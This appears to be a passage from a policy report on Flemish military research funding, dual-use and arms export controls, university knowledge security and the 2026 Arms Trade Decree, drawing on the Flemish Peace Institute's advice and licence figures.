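In the Flemish Defence Plan of 4 April 2025, the government granted VARIO's main request. It abolished the circular, and with it the exclusion of firearms, artillery and ammunition, but kept the ethics committee. The plan gave VLAIO €10 million for military research in 2025, rising to at most €50 million in 2029. In 2023 and 2024, four companies had received a total of €2 million for mainly military projects. The government also announced a defence fund of up to €1 billion, with slightly more than half to come from private investors, and told the public investment companies PMV and LRM to support the sector.

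The plan also called for an investment programme. The Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaamse Innovatie- en Industriestrategie voor Veiligheid en Defensie* describes it as a long-term strategy for the Flemish defence-related industry. The government launched the programme on 6 February 2026. According to Cops, it will make more than €100 million available for military innovation in the coming years, in addition to the defence fund.

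The federal innovation budget provides much more, €3.7 billion up to 2033. The institute's January 2025 advice to the federal Defence Committee dealt with a draft resolution on cooperation in this field. The institute had already argued in 2018 that Flanders should help choose the projects Belgium joins. VARIO agrees, and complained that Flanders still had no structural say and that the regions had no role in DEFRA's calls. Only three of the 27 DEFRA projects brought Flemish and Walloon partners together.

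The institute's advice on the Defence Plan followed on 6 November 2025. It accepted that well-considered investment could contribute to peace, security and strategic autonomy, and set five "crucial conditions", which the institute's annual report does not list. The advice called for renewed investment in diplomacy and international cooperation. Nils Duquet, the director, also objected to the plan's looser criteria and faster procedures for defence projects, because researchers might feel obliged to look for a military link to get their projects processed faster. He wanted PMV and LRM, which have little experience with defence, to assess projects for research security, export control and foreign policy. He asked all the agencies involved to be open about their support for dual-use and military projects.

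The government has met some of the institute's demands. The ethics committee remained after the circular was abolished, which preserves part of the test that the institute recommended in 2018. But when the annual report appeared in 2026, the institute was still asking for the new criteria at PMV and LRM and warning about faster procedures.

Reporting has been a problem since at least 2007, when the institute asked for it. In 2018 the institute asked for separate reports on dual-use and military research if the government relaxed the guideline. Yet VARIO suspected that its own count of dual-use projects was too low, because VLAIO did not try to identify them when companies applied. The 2025 survey took its figures on Flemish subsidies from the government's answer to a written question from a member of parliament. Regular reports that also described the technology would let parliament see whether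 Flemish subsidies were helping to develop weapons that select their own targets.

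## Dual-use technology, universities and arms exports

A company that has developed military technology, with or without a subsidy, usually needs the Flemish Government's permission to sell it abroad. Officials work mainly from lists of controlled products. These lists work well for machine guns or the ingredients of nerve gas, but image-recognition software may not be on any list, and a customer can download it.

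### How Flanders controls an export

The Flemish licensing office, the Dienst Controle Strategische Goederen, handles applications for both military and dual-use goods. An exporter first compares its product with the EU's common military list, which has 22 categories, including separate ones for software and technology. A listed product normally needs a licence under the Arms Trade Decree. For sales outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the office applies EU criteria that include respect for human rights and the law of war in the destination country. Sales within that area count as "transfers", and lighter rules apply.

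The office also has to find out who will use the product. The Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Eindgebruik defensiegerelateerde goederen* (2021) describes end-use control as a combination of assessment criteria, documents about the end use and checks on resale.

If the product is not on the military list, the exporter checks the list in the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. That list essentially combines the lists of international groups that control nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional military technology, according to the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies over de uitdagingen voor het dualusebeleid* (2025). Flemish companies make many dual-use products, including chemicals, microprocessors and infrared cameras.

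The regulation's catch-all rule lets the authorities require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect that it is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The 2012 Arms Trade Decree has its own catch-all rule for unlisted material with a military use. EU sanctions also ban the export of many ordinary commercial goods to Russia.

Under the Dual-Use Regulation, a company that emails controlled software to a customer outside the EU, or lets the customer download it, is exporting it. Customs officers have no parcel to inspect, so these rules depend heavily on exporters knowing and following them.

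### A hypothetical sale to a drone maker

Suppose the company from the first section sells its vehicle-recognition software to a foreign drone maker. If it adapts the software to recognise tanks for an army, the military list probably applies. But it could sell the general version and let the drone maker train it on pictures of tanks. The institute considers the phrase "specially developed or adapted for military use" too vague, and wants Flanders to define it in line with other EU countries.

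The general version would probably not be on the dual-use list either, because ordinary image recognition does not meet the list's technical descriptions. The regulation's catch-all would then apply only if the authorities suspected a prohibited use. A drone maker in a country without an arms embargo could openly supply the country's army, while one in an embargoed country could claim to make drones for farmers.

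Because the software is unlisted, the company could send it electronically without a licence. It could also sell the software to a drone maker elsewhere in the EU, since even most listed dual-use goods move freely between member states. The buyer's government would then decide whether the finished drone could leave the EU.

Even if the company needed a licence, Flemish officials would have to judge the software before the drone maker had finished its product. A later update could turn a drone whose operator approves every target into an autonomous weapon. Officials could set conditions on the software's end use, but would have trouble checking whether the buyer kept to them.

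### Why the institute finds lists inadequate

John Pearson's study *Innovatie & dual-use in het oog van de storm* ("Innovation and dual-use in the eye of the storm"), which the institute published in early 2025, examined how Flemish organisations were coping with such problems. Officials, companies, universities, research centres and civil society organisations took part. Some worried that they were getting more and more responsibility for controls. Companies and universities wanted a clear division of tasks, clearer rules and better information from the government. Some were already using an Australian database to check Chinese universities, but found its reliability hard to judge.

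The study is useful evidence of what these organisations wanted, but it does not measure how often foreign buyers misuse Flemish technology. The institute drew on the study for an advisory note of 21 January 2025, in which it said reality had completely overtaken the traditional approach based on a formal control list.

During the Cold War, civilian companies often adopted military technology, but armies now look for civilian inventions, including AI, robotics and drones. The institute pointed out that Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had obtained Western goods, software and technology for their weapons, much of it freely available. It wanted companies and universities to do more of the checking themselves, with government support, and did not think longer export control lists were the best answer.

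The institute recommended that the government:

- consult widely on a policy framework for strategic autonomy, peace and security, and debate it in parliament;
- publish clear guidance on the catch-all rule and report how it uses it;
- share intelligence and warning signs about suspicious customers;
- introduce Flemish administrative penalties, because only federal customs law currently allows punishment;
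- give parliament an annual report on dual-use trade.

One weakness of more self-regulation is that the company checking a customer also profits from the sale. The institute wanted extra help for small companies and start-ups, which would address a lack of expertise but not this conflict of interest. Penalties would help only where a company breaks a rule, and the company in the hypothetical sale might not break any. Guidance on the catch-all would probably help more with software, since companies would then know when to ask the licensing office about an unlisted product.

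### Universities and the security of research

The institute's earlier dual-use studies were mostly about trade and industry. In 2019 they covered nuclear exports, in 2022 the chemical and biological sectors, and in 2023 the preceding decade of dual-use trade. The 2025 advice focused much more on universities, which may pass on sensitive knowledge through joint projects or foreign researchers without exporting a product.

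For this reason, the institute considered "knowledge security" and ethical review more relevant to universities than formal export controls. It wanted universities to set up or strengthen ethics committees and to teach students how others could misuse their research. It also supported the government's plan for a Flemish knowledge security desk, which would need information from the federal intelligence services. But it warned that a one-sided focus on security could harm open, international science.

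The institute suggested exempting basic research from export control but having an ethics committee assess possible misuse and foreign partnerships. The EU's dual-use list already exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. This exemption is hard to apply to AI, because a researcher can publish a new image-recognition method with working code that a drone maker could use immediately. A review before publication may therefore be the only real check.

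Universities cannot always settle questions about academic collaboration alone. In the Flemish Peace Institute's 2025 annual report, Nils Duquet described how they were struggling with their collaboration with Israel. Since autumn 2024, they had been asking the responsible minister to press for clarity at European level on how they could withdraw from such collaboration, at least temporarily.

### Human rights after the sale

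In January 2025 the institute published a study of human rights due diligence in the defence industry, a subject it had already raised in its *Advies bij het jaarlijkse verslag van de Vlaamse regering* (2023). An arms company's gravest human rights risks usually come after the sale, when a buyer may use a weapon against civilians or pass it on to someone else, whereas a clothing company would probably start by checking its suppliers' factories.

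An export licence does not remove these risks. Officials assess a sale at one moment, but the company may supply spare parts, training and updates for years. A software company may have even more influence than a rifle manufacturer, because it can withhold an update or cut off a customer's access. This influence only helps if the company learns of abuse and is willing to lose the business.

Trade unions and the social-profit employers' federation Verso asked the Flemish government (Vlaamse Regering) to make human rights due diligence binding for every type of licence. The government replied in *Voorontwerp van decreet tot regeling van de in-, uit-, doorvoer en overbrenging*, a note accompanying its draft decree, that companies already need an internal compliance programme to use the more flexible licences. For individual export licences, officials assess human rights themselves. This division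 of work is reasonable before a sale, but it gives a company with an individual licence little obligation to monitor its customer afterwards.

### What the yearly figures reveal

The institute's annual advice on the arms trade relies on the licences the government reports. An individual licence covers one transaction, a global licence covers several recipients in different countries, and a general licence allows any qualifying company to make certain types of sale. The figures for 2021 come from the Vlaams Vredesinstituut (2022), those for 2022 from Cops (2023), in *Vlaamse buitenlandse wapenhandel in 2022*, and those for 2023 from the Vlaams Vredesinstituut (2024). The figures for the last two years come from the Dienst Controle Strategische Goederen's *Samenvatting jaarverslag wapenhandel 2025*.

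| Year | Licensed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About €143 million | Military exports, excluding almost €29 million under global and general licences |
| 2022 | €412 million | Individual licences for exports and transfers |
| 2023 | €164.3 million | Individual licences for exports and transfers |
| 2024 | €100.0 million | Permanent exports outside the EU |
| 2024 | €13.4 million | Individual licences for permanent transfers within the EU |
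| 2025 | €263.2 million | Permanent exports outside the EU |
| 2025 | €102.8 million | Individual licences for permanent transfers within the EU |

Two very large licences linked to the A400M transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter explain the peak in 2022. The 2025 figures suggest strong growth since 2024, but they are not directly comparable with the institute's earlier totals, partly because they include licences for three years of expected sales.

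Belga's *Flanders sees sharp rise in arms export permit requests* (2026) gives a much higher figure for 2025, with applications worth €776 million and no refusals. But the official totals reach that amount only when imports, transit and temporary movements are added to exports. About €100 million of it was for drone equipment that the Belgian army was importing.

The main destinations outside the EU in 2025 were the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, judging by the last known end users. In the first version of the new decree, the Flemish government defined an end user as the last person or organisation known, when officials decide on the licence, to be the one that will use the goods. The unions and Verso say that for components, officials in practice look no further than the next manufacturer. The government insists that it assesses the last known user and does not leave that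 assessment to other member states.

Goods that pass through Flanders without being unloaded or reloaded generally need no licence, so they do not appear in the licence figures. Flanders issued three transit licences in 2020, according to the Vlaams Vredesinstituut's *Advies bij het jaarlijkse verslag van de Vlaamse regering* (2021), but more than three arms shipments may have crossed its territory.

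Exports of software and knowledge are especially hard to track. In 2025 the licensing office issued 14 licences for transfers of military technology, but assigned them no monetary value. A valuable AI design could therefore leave Flanders without adding to the export total. The military list also has no category for autonomous weapons, so the institute cannot use the export figures to calculate how many Flemish parts go into them.

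### The new Arms Trade Decree

The Flemish government (Vlaamse Regering) wanted to replace the 2012 decree because the defence industry found it complex and inflexible. It argued in its *Ontwerp van decreet betreffende de in-, uit-, doorvoer en overbrenging* that Flemish rules were sometimes stricter than the EU's, which made it harder for companies to join international projects. The old decree also made little distinction between parts for a joint programme such as the A400M and exports to a sensitive destination.

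The government first approved a new draft in December 2025 and gave its final approval on 8 May 2026. *Ontwerp Vlaams Wapenhandeldecreet*, an analysis by the research organisation IPIS and Amnesty International, compares the draft with the old decree. The main changes are as follows.

| Subject | 2012 decree | Draft of 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint military programmes | Transfers need a licence | Certain transfers need no licence |
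| General licences | Transfers within Europe only | Also some exports to selected NATO or Wassenaar countries |
| Assessment criteria | Include specific Flemish criteria | Refer to the EU's criteria |
| Catch-all for unlisted goods | Applies automatically | Applies when the government decides case by case |
| Transit with reloading | Usually needs a licence | More exemptions |

IPIS and Amnesty thought the licence exemption went further than EU law allows and conflicted with the UN Arms Trade Treaty. The unions and Verso had made a similar complaint about an earlier draft. The government told them that an EU directive permits the exemption and that the exemption follows the latest European proposals. IPIS's objection seems strongest for programmes with partners outside the EU, whose governments do not have to apply EU export criteria. Taking part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control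 group that Russia helped found, does not guarantee careful controls.

The government argued it was also tightening some controls. Companies using general licences would need a compliance programme and would have to report twice a year and pass on information about the end user, even after the sale. The employers' organisations Voka and UNIZO welcomed the draft but complained that some of the information duties went too far. IPIS and Amnesty were more concerned that only applicants for individual licences would have to submit an end-user certificate. The certificate obliges the buyer to state how it will use the goods, which the exporter may not know.

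If the hypothetical software company joined a European drone programme and developed a military version of its product, it might be able to send this version to a French partner without a Flemish licence. France would then decide where the finished drones could go. In The Brussels Times' *Flemish Government approves new arms trade decree*, the peace group Vredesactie warned that drone or fighter jet parts could similarly pass through France or Germany to high-risk countries. IPIS and Amnesty warned that exempt transfers would also escape reporting afterwards. If so, the institute would have even less information for its yearly advice.

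The government had promised in its Defence Plan to seek the institute's advice on the revision. But according to IPIS's *Flemish government weakens controls on the arms trade*, the institute published its advice on the draft without a government request. Belga's *Amnesty International expresses concern over new Flemish arms trade decree* lists the institute among the draft's early critics.

In its 2023 advice, the institute urged Flanders to get the principles of its own decree written into European rules as far as possible. The government also wants Flanders and the EU to have similar rules, but it plans to drop the Flemish requirements that go beyond the European ones. Both approaches could eventually give companies a level playing field. The government's approach works sooner, but Flanders gives up its stricter standards without getting anything in return from other member states.

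The Council of State did not check the draft against the international rules on the arms trade, citing complexity and lack of time. IPIS and Amnesty therefore asked the Flemish Parliament to do so. Parliament adopted the decree on 15 July 2026, less than ten weeks after the government's approval, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Reform of the Flemish Arms Trade Decree*. The decree had not entered into force when the law firm published its analysis. The dispute over the exemptions could still go to court.
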